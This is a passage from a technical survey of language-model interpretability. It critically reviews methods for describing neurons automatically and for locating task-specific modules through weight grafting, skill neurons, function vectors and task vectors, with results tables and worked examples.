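Here $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the module's responses to the original collection. Suppose the module averages 3.1 on sentences of praise and 0.7 on the others, and $\sigma_f$ is 1.2. The score for "praise" is then (3.1 − 0.7) / 1.2 = 2.0, so the average response is two standard deviations higher on sentences of praise. SASC returns the candidate with the highest score.

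A high score shows that the module responds to the kind of text described, but the module may also respond to other kinds. For example, if a neuron responds to any praise, the description "praise for the acting" would probably score about as well as "praise", because sentences praising the acting would activate the neuron and neutral sentences would not.

The procedure needs only a text and a number, so it can run on a module of any language model, fine-tuned or prompted. Singh and colleagues also applied it to models that predict how small regions of the brain respond to spoken stories. Running the method on a new model is easier than establishing whether its descriptions are right.

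### Modules with known answers

Singh and colleagues first built 54 artificial modules whose correct descriptions they knew. Each one measures how close a text is to a key phrase, such as "sports", according to a model that turns texts into vectors. The researchers then checked by hand whether SASC's description meant essentially the same as the key phrase. They compared the full method with a version that skips the scoring step:

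| Condition | With scoring | Without scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable text collection | 88% | 75% |
| Collection on another subject | 67% | 54% |
| Noise added to the responses | 68% | 46% |

Scoring helps in every row. It seems to help most with noise, but the researchers added noise only in the first step, so the second step could use clean responses to correct errors. A real module that responded erratically would disturb both steps. The middle row reflects a more basic limit, since the helper is unlikely to propose "mathematics" if nothing in the collection is about mathematics.

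The modules were also easy to describe by design, since each one responds to a single short phrase. Two of them came from collections of texts for and against environmentalism, but both measure closeness to the word "environmentalism", so SASC only had to find the topic, not the stance. A neuron in a language model may not have a description this simple, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes one exists.

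### Descriptions of a pre-trained BERT

For a more realistic test, Singh and colleagues used 1,500 directions that earlier researchers had found in BERT's activations by dictionary learning, a technique closely related to sparse autoencoders. The earlier researchers had written descriptions of some of these directions. SASC's description scored higher than the human one in 61% of 31 comparisons, and the average score was 1.6 for SASC and 1.0 for the human descriptions.

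This is weaker evidence than it seems. If the two kinds of description were equally good, SASC would win at least 19 of 31 comparisons about one time in seven. SASC also chooses the best of five candidates by the same score that decides the comparison, whereas the human descriptions were not selected this way. The score can also be low for a description that looks right. For one direction, the human label "Numerical values" and SASC's label "numbers" both scored slightly below zero. Singh and colleagues conclude only that the descriptions can be of similar quality, which the results support.

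They then tested whether the descriptions help explain a module's role in a task. For three datasets, they trained a simple classifier on the strengths of the directions at every layer, took the 25 directions with the largest weights, and judged how many had descriptions relevant to the task. The share was 0.96 for AG News, where the task is to sort headlines by subject. It was 0.44 for film reviews and 0.35 for Emotion, a set of tweets labelled with feelings such as joy and anger. Among the top ten directions, the shares were higher, at 1.00, 0.80 and 0.50 respectively.

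The tasks probably differ in part because short phrases reveal more in some than in others. "Professional sports teams" is an obvious clue to a headline's subject, and three words are enough to mention a team, but the feeling in a tweet often depends on the whole message. An irrelevant description can still be accurate, since a classifier can use a direction that only correlates with a label.

Singh and colleagues trained only the simple classifier and kept the pre-trained BERT's weights fixed, so the results don't show how well SASC describes a fine-tuned model, let alone a prompted one.

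### Predicting a neuron's activations

At about the same time, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI applied a similar idea on a much larger scale. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, they used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 XL. According to EleutherAI, an AI research group, the model that writes each description is given a list of tokens with the neuron's activation next to each one. This list shows which word in a passage activated the neuron, whereas SASC gets only one number for a whole phrase.

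To test a description, another model, the simulator, reads it along with a passage and predicts the neuron's activation at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Suppose a neuron's activations on "the acting is superb" are 0, 2, 0 and 8. Given the description "responds to praise", a simulator might predict 0, 5, 0 and 9, which gives a correlation of 0.95.

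Few descriptions do this well. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, report that only about 1,000 of the neurons scored 0.8 or more, while Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, report 1,700. Both counts are less than 0.6% of the neurons. A low score doesn't always mean a poor description, because the simulator may have misread a good one. High scores are equally hard to interpret, Feldhus and Kopf object, because they may come from the description or from the simulator's own skill at finding patterns.

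### False positives and missed activations

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of these high-scoring descriptions more strictly. They treated each description as a prediction that the neuron is active on the text described and on nothing else. The prediction fails if the neuron is inactive on text that fits the description or active on text that doesn't.

To find false positives, where the description fits but the neuron is inactive, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases covered by the description and write a sentence with each. To find missed activations, they searched a large collection for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered it. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and removed mistakes. For example, the neuron described as responding to "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.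 It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence that mentions no day.

On average, the neuron was active for 64% of the text its description covered, and the description covered 50% of the text that activated the neuron. The test is harsh in one respect, because it counts any activation above zero. A neuron that responds strongly to weekdays and very slightly to many other words would score badly, even though "days of the week" describes most of what it does. But weak activations can't explain the false positives, where the neuron didn't respond at all to text its description covered.

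Huang and colleagues explain how such descriptions could have scored so well. The simulation test used ten passages, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. A neuron might respond only to "2000" but have the description "the years 2000 and 2001". The test would reveal that half of this description is wrong only if one of the random passages contained "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance is about 0.5%. SASC is less exposed to this problem because it generates its test sentences from the description, so some would probably mention 2001. However, it averages the responses, so the description could still get a positive score.

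Some descriptions are too vague to test. More than 30% of those by Bills and colleagues contain the phrase "related to". A description such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" might include all Italian food or only pizza toppings. Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language, but this would lose much of the appeal of descriptions that anyone can read.

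### Whether the described neurons affect the answer

To find out whether the neurons also affect the output, Huang and colleagues tried to change the model's answers by changing neurons with the relevant descriptions.

An interchange intervention can test whether a neuron carries the year in the prompt "The year after 2023 is". The researcher first runs the model on "The year after 2000 is" and records the neuron's activation, then runs the original prompt with that value in place of the neuron's own. If the neuron carries the year, the model's answer should change from "2024" to "2001".

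Single neurons rarely change an answer, so Huang and colleagues intervened on groups of neurons with similar descriptions, such as those about numbers, verbs, expressions of time or locations. The tasks included changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. Choosing neurons by their descriptions worked about as well as choosing them at random, except for numbers, where it worked somewhat better. Choosing neurons whose activations were high on the relevant words and low on others worked far better. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect.

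So the feed-forward blocks contained neurons that mattered for these concepts, but the descriptions were a poor guide to which ones. The better method had an advantage because it selected neurons using the words in the test prompts, whereas GPT-4 wrote its descriptions without information about the tasks. Still, anyone using the descriptions to edit a model or check it for bias would also be relying on text written without information about their task.

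These experiments are also among the few in this line of work that set the task with a prompt. They used GPT-2 XL, a base model, with prompts only a sentence or so long. Even in this simple setting, descriptions that had passed one test did little to help predict what the neurons did.

### One neuron, three apparent meanings

Another objection predates all these automatic methods. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through a pre-trained BERT without fine-tuning it. They used "neuron" to mean one of the 768 numbers in the model's final activation at the marker in front of each sentence. For each of 25 randomly chosen neurons, they read the ten sentences from a dataset that gave it the highest values.

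In questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia sentences, it seemed to respond to historical events, or perhaps to sentences that begin with a date. In novels, the sentences that activated it most described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each pattern was clear enough that anyone using only one dataset would have had little reason to doubt it. Across the four datasets, the annotated neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each.

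The researchers also tested whether neurons were more likely than random directions in activation space to produce a recognizable pattern. Pairs of annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, 82% of the sets from random directions, and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. A clear pattern is therefore poor evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit, since a random direction is about as likely to produce one.

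Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect mainly to how sentences are arranged in activation space. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences that lie furthest in any direction are often neighbours and have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences in one dataset don't resemble those in another. Annotators also contributed, because some found patterns much more readily than others.

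Some of BERT's neurons relate consistently to particular words across datasets, but most relations found in one dataset don't hold in all four. The researchers counted how often a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs, against 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, though chance alone would produce almost none.

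SASC's scoring step might not catch this error. If SASC drew its text from Quora, it might describe neuron 221 as responding to questions about songs, generate new questions about songs, and find that they activate the neuron. If it drew its text from Wikipedia, a description about historical events might pass in the same way. Each description could be true of some text without describing the neuron's behavior in general.

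*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that predict one particular next token may avoid the illusion, because they should behave consistently wherever that token is likely. The study also drew its examples from a deliberately mixed collection of text, and the examples that most strongly activated each neuron studied came from at least two parts of that collection. But the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text.

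### Several descriptions for one neuron

Researchers can give several descriptions to a neuron that responds to several unrelated things. The method in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) takes 1,000 web excerpts on which a neuron's average activation is in the top 1% and sorts them into five clusters by meaning. A language model then describes each cluster from the 20 excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly. If the five descriptions are alike, the neuron probably has one main meaning. Bills and colleagues had marked one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but its clusters included quantities, personal experiences and the words "a" and "an".

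To score a description, the researchers generated text to fit it and compared the neuron's activations on that text with its activations on ordinary text. The measure is AUC, so a useless description should score about 0.5. The researchers reported both the best of a neuron's five descriptions and the average of all five:

| Descriptions tested | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, each neuron's own | 0.85 | 0.65 |
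| GPT-2 XL, taken from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each neuron's own | 0.71 | 0.52 |

The single descriptions by Bills and colleagues scored 0.64 on GPT-2 XL. The researchers emphasise the 0.85, but a method with five attempts has a clear advantage over a method with one. The second row shows how large that advantage is, since even descriptions of other neurons reach 0.65 when only the best of five counts. On average, the new descriptions are no better than the old ones, but they contain real information about the neurons, since both figures in the first row are well above those in the second.

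The result for Llama, an assistant model, is more worrying because its average of 0.52 is no better than guessing. The best of five reaches 0.71, but the researchers ran the check with other neurons' descriptions only on GPT-2 XL, so it is unclear how much of that is luck. The same procedure described the newer model's neurons less well, but the two models differ in size, training and much else, so the cause is unknown.

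### Describing what a module does to the output

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) proposed two methods for describing a module by the words it promotes in the model's output, rather than by the inputs that activate it.

The simpler method multiplies a neuron's fixed output vector by the matrix that produces the model's logits, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. If "wonderful" and "superb" have the highest scores, the neuron pushes the output towards praise. The calculation requires no input text, but it ignores any effect the neuron has through later layers. The second method includes those effects by fixing the neuron at a high value while the model processes 32 random passages of 32 tokens each, then finding the tokens whose logits change most. In both cases, a language model turns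 the list of tokens into a description.

The researchers tested these descriptions in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote sentences that should and should not activate the module, much as in SASC, and a description passed if the module's average activation was higher on the first group. In the output test, they amplified the module while the model continued openings such as "I think", then repeated this with two other modules. A language model then picked which of the three sets of text matched the description, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

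Descriptions based on activating text generally did better on the input test, and descriptions based on output did better on the output test, often by wide margins. For the method that amplifies the module, part of the advantage on the output test arises because the test amplifies the module too. Combining the two kinds of information usually gave the best results on both tests. Even so, the success rate on the output test was only about 45% to 50% for modules in the feed-forward blocks.

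The two kinds of description often differ. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared them by hand for 100 learned features whose descriptions had passed both tests. Only 41% of the pairs were similar. In another 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and in 23% the two described different aspects of the same feature. For instance, one feature was active on text about business competition and promoted words related to war. Together, the two descriptions suggest that the feature helps the model produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The remaining 13% of pairs had no clear relation.

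This result explains part of what Huang and colleagues found. A neuron can respond to numbers without affecting a numerical answer, and replacing its activation then leaves the answer unchanged. We can't tell from a description of the neuron's inputs whether it affects the answer.

The output methods also showed that some seemingly inactive modules can be activated. Some learned features are called "dead" because no text in a large collection activates them, but whether a feature seems inactive can depend on the texts used, as can its apparent meaning. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts using the tokens that dead features promote or suppress. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features tested in the running sum between layers and 9% of those tested in feed-forward blocks. Most of the successful prompts consisted of a single token after the marker that begins a text.

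### What short texts leave out

Gur-Arieh and colleagues included Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in their tests, so these methods can run on assistant models. But the texts were still short. SASC generates candidate descriptions from three-word phrases and tests them on single sentences. The passages used to measure a neuron's effect were 32 tokens long. PRISM's excerpts have up to 512 tokens, but they come from ordinary web pages and contain no task for the model.

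A few-shot prompt for film reviews might contain an instruction, ten labelled reviews, a new review and the word "Answer". If the BERT results carry over, a neuron's strongest responses in such prompts could suggest a meaning that no ordinary dataset would.

Averaging over tokens makes the comparison even harder. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on "joy" and 0 elsewhere. Its average is 2 over a three-token phrase and 0.02 over a 300-token prompt. If its activation is instead 0.5 on each of 40 labels and line breaks in the prompt, those add 0.067 to the average, more than three times as much as "joy" does. The neuron then looks like a neuron for praise in short phrases, even though its average over the prompt mostly reflects the format.

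The modules that matter most to the answer may be the hardest to interpret by testing them on short phrases. A neuron at a decoder's last token, which can draw on the whole prompt, might respond when the review is favourable overall. If a researcher runs it on a three-word phrase that ends in "Answer" and contains no review, the neuron may appear inactive or seem to respond to the word itself. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that SASC misses patterns that need a long context, such as a word's position in a sequence. Its scores in BERT also tended to be lower in later layers, perhaps because modules there depend more on context, or because what they respond to is harder to put into words.

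SASC could be adapted to this setting because it defines a module so broadly. A researcher could keep the prompt fixed, insert thousands of different reviews, and record the neuron's activation at the last token. The module would then map each review to a number, and the helper could summarise the reviews that produced the highest values. This need not take much compute. In a decoder, the instruction and examples come before the new review and aren't affected by it, so the model has to process them only once.

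Comparing the resulting description with one from plain text would test whether the explanation transfers. The description would still cover only what the neuron responds to in a prompt with that wording and those examples. To test whether the neuron affects the label, the researcher could use the intervention of Huang and colleagues, replacing the neuron's activation on an unfavourable review with its activation on a favourable one and checking whether the label changes.

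## Finding modules by the task they carry out

A description of what activates a neuron doesn't show whether the neuron matters to a particular task. Researchers interested in a task, such as labelling film reviews, can instead search the model for the parts that perform it. In a fine-tuned model, they can search among the weights that fine-tuning changed. Prompting doesn't change any weights, so in a prompted model they have to look for activity that appears when the prompt sets the task.

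### Grafting fine-tuned weights

Fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, but most of the changes may be unimportant. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, looked for the few that matter. Their method copies some fine-tuned weights onto the pre-trained model and leaves all the others at their original values. If $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ are the weights before and after fine-tuning, the grafted model has the weights

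$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \gamma \odot (\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}})$$

The mask $\gamma$ has a 1 for each weight that takes its fine-tuned value and a 0 for each weight that keeps its original value, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. For example, if fine-tuning changes three weights from (0.5, −0.2, 0.8) to (0.6, 0.3, 0.7) and the mask is (0, 1, 0), the grafted weights are (0.5, 0.3, 0.8).

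Nobody could try every possible mask, so the researchers let its entries vary continuously between 0 and 1. They started from the weights that had moved furthest and took 100 steps of gradient descent to reduce the grafted model's errors on the task. For RoBERTa, masks covering at most 0.01% of the weights, fewer than 8,500, were enough to keep about 95% or more of the fine-tuned accuracy on most of 13 tasks. GPT-2 needed 0.05%. These are some of the results for RoBERTa, in per cent:

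| Task | Fine-tuned accuracy | Grafted accuracy | Texts given the same label by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 92.3 | 92.4 | 95.3 |
| News topics (AG News) | 92.7 | 91.1 | 95.1 |
| Does the sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 88.0 | 84.7 | 88.9 |
| Does one sentence follow from the other? (MNLI) | 81.8 | 78.0 | 86.4 |

The 95% figure slightly overstates how much accuracy the graft keeps, because it includes correct guesses. On QNLI, guessing is right half the time, so the graft keeps 34.7 of the 38 points above chance, or 91%.

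A more serious worry is that the search uses labelled examples, so it might find a new solution to the task instead of the one that fine-tuning found. The last column is evidence against this. The two models agree on 89% of QNLI examples, but would agree on only about 76% if they made their mistakes independently. The graft therefore reproduces many of the fine-tuned model's mistakes, but not its overconfidence. On QNLI, the average gap between confidence and accuracy is 10.2 points for the fine-tuned model and 1.0 for the grafted model. The grafted models also did about five points better on some unfamiliar kinds of text. These differences make the grafted models better classifiers, but they also make the graft an incomplete explanation of the fine-tuned model.

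The selected weights can't do the task without the other pre-trained weights. When Panigrahi and colleagues set those other weights to zero, the model failed even with a mask covering 90% of the weights. The small region is better understood as an adjustment that directs the pre-trained model's existing abilities towards the task.

Whether such a region exists also depends on the training procedure. The results above come from stochastic gradient descent, a simple procedure. When the researchers fine-tuned on one task with AdamW, a common alternative, they found no small region that worked well unless they had also penalised changes to the weights during training. Two models can therefore perform a task about equally well even though only one has a compact module for it.

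The researchers also fine-tuned one model on eight tasks at once and searched for a region for each task. The regions overlapped little, though somewhat more for similar tasks, such as two kinds of sentiment analysis. Grafting one region mostly helped its own task and a few related ones. Some of this help went only one way. The region for one dataset of paraphrases (MRPC) helped with another (QQP), but QQP's region did not help with MRPC.

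### Neurons that predict the label

Another approach looks for neurons whose activations predict the answer. *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2022) does this with prompt tuning, which lies between fine-tuning and ordinary prompting. Prompt tuning puts a few vectors, called soft prompts, in front of the input and trains them on labelled examples, while the model's weights stay fixed. They take the place of tokens but don't have to correspond to any words.

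For each neuron in RoBERTa, the researchers calculated the average activation at a soft-prompt position over the training texts. They treated an activation above the average as a prediction of "positive" and one below it as "negative". A neuron's predictivity is 0.9 if these predictions are right for either 90% or 10% of reviews, because a neuron that is reliably less active for positive reviews is just as informative. Its final score is its predictivity at the best position in each soft prompt, averaged over five separately trained prompts. The researchers call the highest-scoring neurons skill neurons.

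For tasks with two labels, a single neuron could predict the answer about as accurately as the whole model. The table compares this result with the best neuron under prompts that nobody had trained, and with the best neuron in a model with random weights (all in per cent):

| | SST-2 film reviews | IMDB film reviews | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model, trained soft prompt | 91.8 | 91.6 | 85.7 |
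| Best neuron, trained soft prompt | 91.6 | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| Best neuron, prompt written by a person | 83.3 | 75.1 | 65.2 |
| Best neuron, random soft prompt | 78.1 | 76.7 | 69.5 |
| Best neuron, random model | 52.8 | 58.0 | 54.3 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the neurons acquired their skills in pre-training and that prompt tuning makes them easier to see. The last two rows support the first claim, since even a random prompt reveals far more in a trained model than in a random one. But the results in the third row, which is closest to how people use prompted models, are much weaker than those in the second. On two of the three tasks, a written prompt revealed no more than a random one. In line with this, *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning* (2023) defines skill neurons in relation to task-specific prompts, not as a fixed property of the model.

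A neuron that predicts the label doesn't necessarily help to produce it. The soft-prompt positions can attend to the whole review, so a neuron there might only reflect an answer that earlier layers have already computed. To test whether skill neurons affect the output, the researchers added random noise to their activations. Noise in a task's top skill neurons reduced accuracy much more than noise in randomly chosen neurons. On tweet sentiment classification, noise in the skill neurons for film reviews also reduced accuracy more than noise in those for unrelated tasks. The researchers also fixed 98% of the neurons in the top nine of RoBERTa's 12 layers at their average activations, so that only the skill neurons there could vary. With prompt tuning, accuracy still reached 89.3% on SST-2 but fell from 76.8% to 70.0% on MNLI.

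Skill neurons also mattered in models adapted by training only bias terms or only small added layers. Both methods leave the neurons' main weights unchanged, so the experiments don't show whether the same neurons keep their roles after ordinary fine-tuning, which can change those weights.

### Groups of neurons

Neurons may also work together in groups. A mixture-of-experts model divides some of its feed-forward blocks into groups of neurons, called experts, and sends each token through only some of them. In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) studied one such model, Switch Transformer, and an ordinary model, T5. They sorted T5's neurons into groups after pre-training, using correlations between the neurons, without changing how T5 computes its output.

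One study measured how well each neuron could predict the answers to 576 narrow questions, most of them about which sense of a word a sentence used. Eight of the questions came from standard labelling tasks, including SST-2. For each question, the study marked the most predictive 1% of neurons in each layer and checked whether they were concentrated in particular groups. For the labelling tasks, 12% of T5's groups contained significantly more marked neurons than expected by chance, compared with 0.7% of random groups of the same size.

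Adding noise to the top tenth of the groups in T5's last four layers, about 3% of all its groups, reduced accuracy to chance. Noise in groups eventually did more damage than noise in the same number of individually selected neurons, which suggests that neurons in a group depend on one another. The researchers measured specialisation in pre-trained models that had not been fine-tuned for these tasks, so skill localisation is the only method described so far that finds something produced by ordinary fine-tuning.

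### Function vectors

For prompted models, the best-known method looks for attention heads that carry information about the task from the examples to the end of the prompt. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, using tasks such as naming the opposite of a word or the capital of a country. Their prompts contained only example pairs followed by a new word, with no instructions, so the model had to infer the task from the examples.

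The first step is to record each head's output at the last token and average it over many prompts for the same task. If $a_h(p)$ is the output of head $h$ for prompt $p$, and $P_t$ is the set of prompts for task $t$, the average is

$$\bar{a}_h^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_h(p)$$

Averaging removes most of what is specific to one prompt, such as the new word, and keeps what the prompts have in common.

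The second step measures which heads influence the answer. The researchers shuffle the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might be paired with "small" instead of "cold", which usually prevents the model from working out the task. They then replace one head's output with its average from the intact prompts and measure how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rises:

$$\text{effect of } h = p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\ a_h := \bar{a}_h^{\,t}) - p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

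If the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.25, the effect is 0.15. The researchers average this effect over prompts and tasks and keep the heads with the largest averages, 10 of the 448 in the six-billion-parameter GPT-J and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B.

Finally, they add up the average outputs of the selected heads, $A$, to form the function vector for the task:

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in A} \bar{a}_h^{\,t}$$

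To test it, they give the model a new word with no examples and add $v_t$ to the activation at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. These are the average accuracies for six tasks, in per cent:

| Model | No examples | No examples, vector added | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
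| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

The figures count only words the model got right when given ten proper examples, so they measure how much of its ability the vector restores. With the vector but no examples, GPT-J was 46% accurate on 34 further tasks, and Llama 2 70B was 74% accurate. Accuracy varied widely between tasks. In one test, the vector for capitals worked for 83% of words and the vector for past tenses for 20%.

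The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. When prompted with "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J produced an antonym of x 2% of the time without the antonym vector and 53% of the time with it. This suggests that the vector represents the task itself and not only the layout of the example prompts.

Adding the vector in late layers had little effect, so Todd and colleagues conclude that it triggers a procedure that later layers carry out, rather than performing the task itself. They also checked whether the vector only raises the probability of typical answers. When they converted the vector for capitals into token probabilities, the top tokens were cities. But a new vector built to match only the top 100 tokens worked for 58% of words instead of 83%, and for antonyms the figure fell from 48% to 5%. For film reviews, a vector that only promoted "positive" and "negative"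 would make the model answer in the right form without helping it choose the right label.

The same heads can serve many tasks, with only the content of their outputs differing between tasks. This finding is partly a result of the method, which selects heads by their average effect over all tasks and so might miss a head that mattered greatly for antonyms and for nothing else. But the shared set worked well on so many tasks that they can't each rely entirely on separate heads.

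### Task vectors and their limits

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found something similar without selecting any heads. They ended each prompt with an unrelated word and an arrow, and stored the whole activation at the arrow in a middle layer. They then ran the model on a new word and an arrow with no examples, and replaced the activation at the arrow with the stored one. Across 18 tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy that the examples had given, compared with 10% to 20% without the stored activation.

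Todd and colleagues had less success than Hendel and colleagues. In their experiment, averaged activations raised GPT-J's accuracy without examples from 5.5% to only 9.5%. They added the average to the existing activation at a layer fixed in advance, whereas Hendel and colleagues replaced the activation and chose the layer that worked best on separate data. The two groups also tested different tasks. A low success rate may therefore depend as much on how researchers insert a vector as on what it contains.

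Hendel and colleagues also tested whether the vector would override examples of a different task. They gave the model examples of turning verbs into the past tense but inserted the vector for turning them into "-ing" forms. The model produced "-ing" forms 95% of the time. In two similar tests, its output matched the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. The later layers could still use the examples, so this is good evidence that they normally get the task mainly from the activation at the arrow.

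All these tasks were simple, and those of Hendel and colleagues had one-token answers. The researchers acknowledge that harder tasks may need more than one vector. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) sets a stricter standard, counting a vector as successfully formed only if the model does better with it than with no examples, and nearly as well as with the examples themselves. GPT-J's function vectors clearly meet the first condition but not the second. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) says it is poorly understood how the vectors arise and work, and conjectures that each is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt.

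*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes function-vector heads from induction heads, which copy patterns of tokens from earlier in the text. It scores each head across 37 tasks. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) applies the function-vector method to models that process images as well as text.

Heads that encode which task to do are different from heads that perform it. Feldhus and Kopf describe MAPS, a 2025 method that looks for the second kind in the model's weights. It converts a head's weight matrices into a table of which output tokens the head promotes for each input token, then checks how well the table matches a known relation, such as country to capital. MAPS needs no prompt, so its result doesn't depend on how the user sets the task. But the weights show only what a head could do, and the model may perform the task another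 way for a given prompt.

### From a concept to a set of heads

A function vector starts from a task. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, start from a concept vector, which connects the search for concepts with the search for modules. Their method, attention module discovery, takes a vector $v$ for a concept such as "French" and a set of texts $D$ that express it. It scores each head by how closely the direction of its output matches that of $v$:

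$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{p \in D} \cos(a_h(p), v)$$

The heads with the highest scores form the module. In the assistant model Gemma 2 2B, the researchers selected five of the 208 heads for each of four concepts, using vectors from a sparse autoencoder. They multiplied those heads' outputs by a number $s$, which weakens the module if it is between 0 and 1 and strengthens it if it is above 1.

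The score doesn't depend on the size of a head's output. If the concept vector is (1, 0), a head with output (0.1, 0) gets the maximum score of 1. A head with output (3, 3) gets only 0.71, although it adds 30 times as much of the concept. The researchers acknowledge that the method isn't causal and that a module may contain too many heads or too few.

The clearest result is for French. On 3,188 questions in French, setting $s$ to −1 for the five heads reduced the share of answers in French from 85% to 2%. These heads can therefore control the language of the answer. But setting $s$ to −1 reverses a module's contribution, while removing the module would mean setting $s$ to 0. If a head normally adds 2 units towards French, removing it takes away 2, whereas reversing it takes away 4 and pushes the model towards another language. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much French the model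 would produce without those heads.

For reasoning, the researchers took activations from problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and strengthened the five best-matching heads. Accuracy rose from 84.6% to 85.4% in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and from 54.4% to 56.7% in the base model Gemma 7B, gains of 11 and 31 correct answers on the test's 1,319 questions. The researchers also tried several values of $s$ and reported one for each model, which could account for some of the smaller gain. Because the vector came from math problems, the evidence does not justify calling the result a "reasoning module".

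Su and colleagues also repeated the search on the base version of Gemma 2 2B. Across the four concepts, 19 of the 20 selected heads were the same as in the assistant version. This suggests that the further training left the modules in place, but the comparison covers only one pair of models, and it is between a base model and an assistant rather than between a model fine-tuned for one task and a prompted one.

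### What damage to a module shows

Many of these studies damage a part of the model, find that performance on a task drops, and infer that the part carries out that task. But performance would also drop if the part did something more general that the task depends on, just as a broken fuel pump stops a car from turning corners even though the pump doesn't steer.

Some parts of a model serve many tasks. When Zhang and colleagues added noise to the groups that best predicted the labels of four datasets, accuracy also fell sharply on five other datasets that they hadn't used to choose the groups. Those groups may do something that all the tasks require, such as comparing two sentences or producing any valid label. Reversing the "San Francisco" module in Gemma had similarly broad effects. When asked for five cities in California, the model left out San Francisco but listed New York, London and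 Chicago.

Measuring other tasks too makes the inference stronger. If damage to one module hurts sentiment labelling but not topic labelling, and damage to another does the opposite, neither effect can be due to a part that both tasks need equally. Wang and colleagues came close to this test by showing that skill neurons matter most for tasks of the same type. However, neurons for one type of task can still matter for another, so the difference was one of degree.

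Measuring the damage from removing one part at a time can also miss parts that contribute. Suppose two heads detect praise with strengths 5 and 4, and later layers use whichever is stronger. Removing the first lowers the signal from 5 to 4, and removing the second changes nothing. Each head seems to matter little, yet removing both eliminates the signal. A search that ranks heads individually could leave out both.

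A model can also learn to compensate for blocked modules. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Switch Transformer after blocking the experts in its last four layers that specialised in a task. Average performance on seven tasks fell only from 73.23 to 72.78. When they instead allowed the model to use only the specialised experts in those layers, it rose to 74.45. The specialised experts were therefore more useful than the others, but not essential. A module that matters in a pre-trained model may be unnecessary once the model has been fine-tuned without it, although this experiment doesn't show that the remaining experts could have taken over before fine-tuning.

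Todd and colleagues added a part's activity where it was missing. This avoids some of these problems, because general disruption would rarely make a model produce the right capital. But, as with steering, success doesn't show that the model normally relies on the added activity. The best evidence combines both kinds of test with measurements on other tasks.

### Changed weights and changed activity

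Even a module that passed all these tests in a fine-tuned model might have no counterpart in a prompted one, because the methods identify different kinds of object. Panigrahi and colleagues identify a set of weight changes that is the same for every input. Todd and colleagues identify a set of heads and the average activity that a certain kind of prompt produces in them. As Hendel and colleagues point out, "task vector" originally meant a direction in weight space, and they reused the name for activations, so two papers about task vectors may describe different things.

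Suppose part of a model multiplies an input of 3 by a weight of 1. Fine-tuning could raise the output from 3 to 6 by doubling the weight, and a prompt could do the same by doubling the input. Comparing the weights before and after would reveal only the first change. With prompting, $\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$ is zero for every weight, so no graft changes the model.

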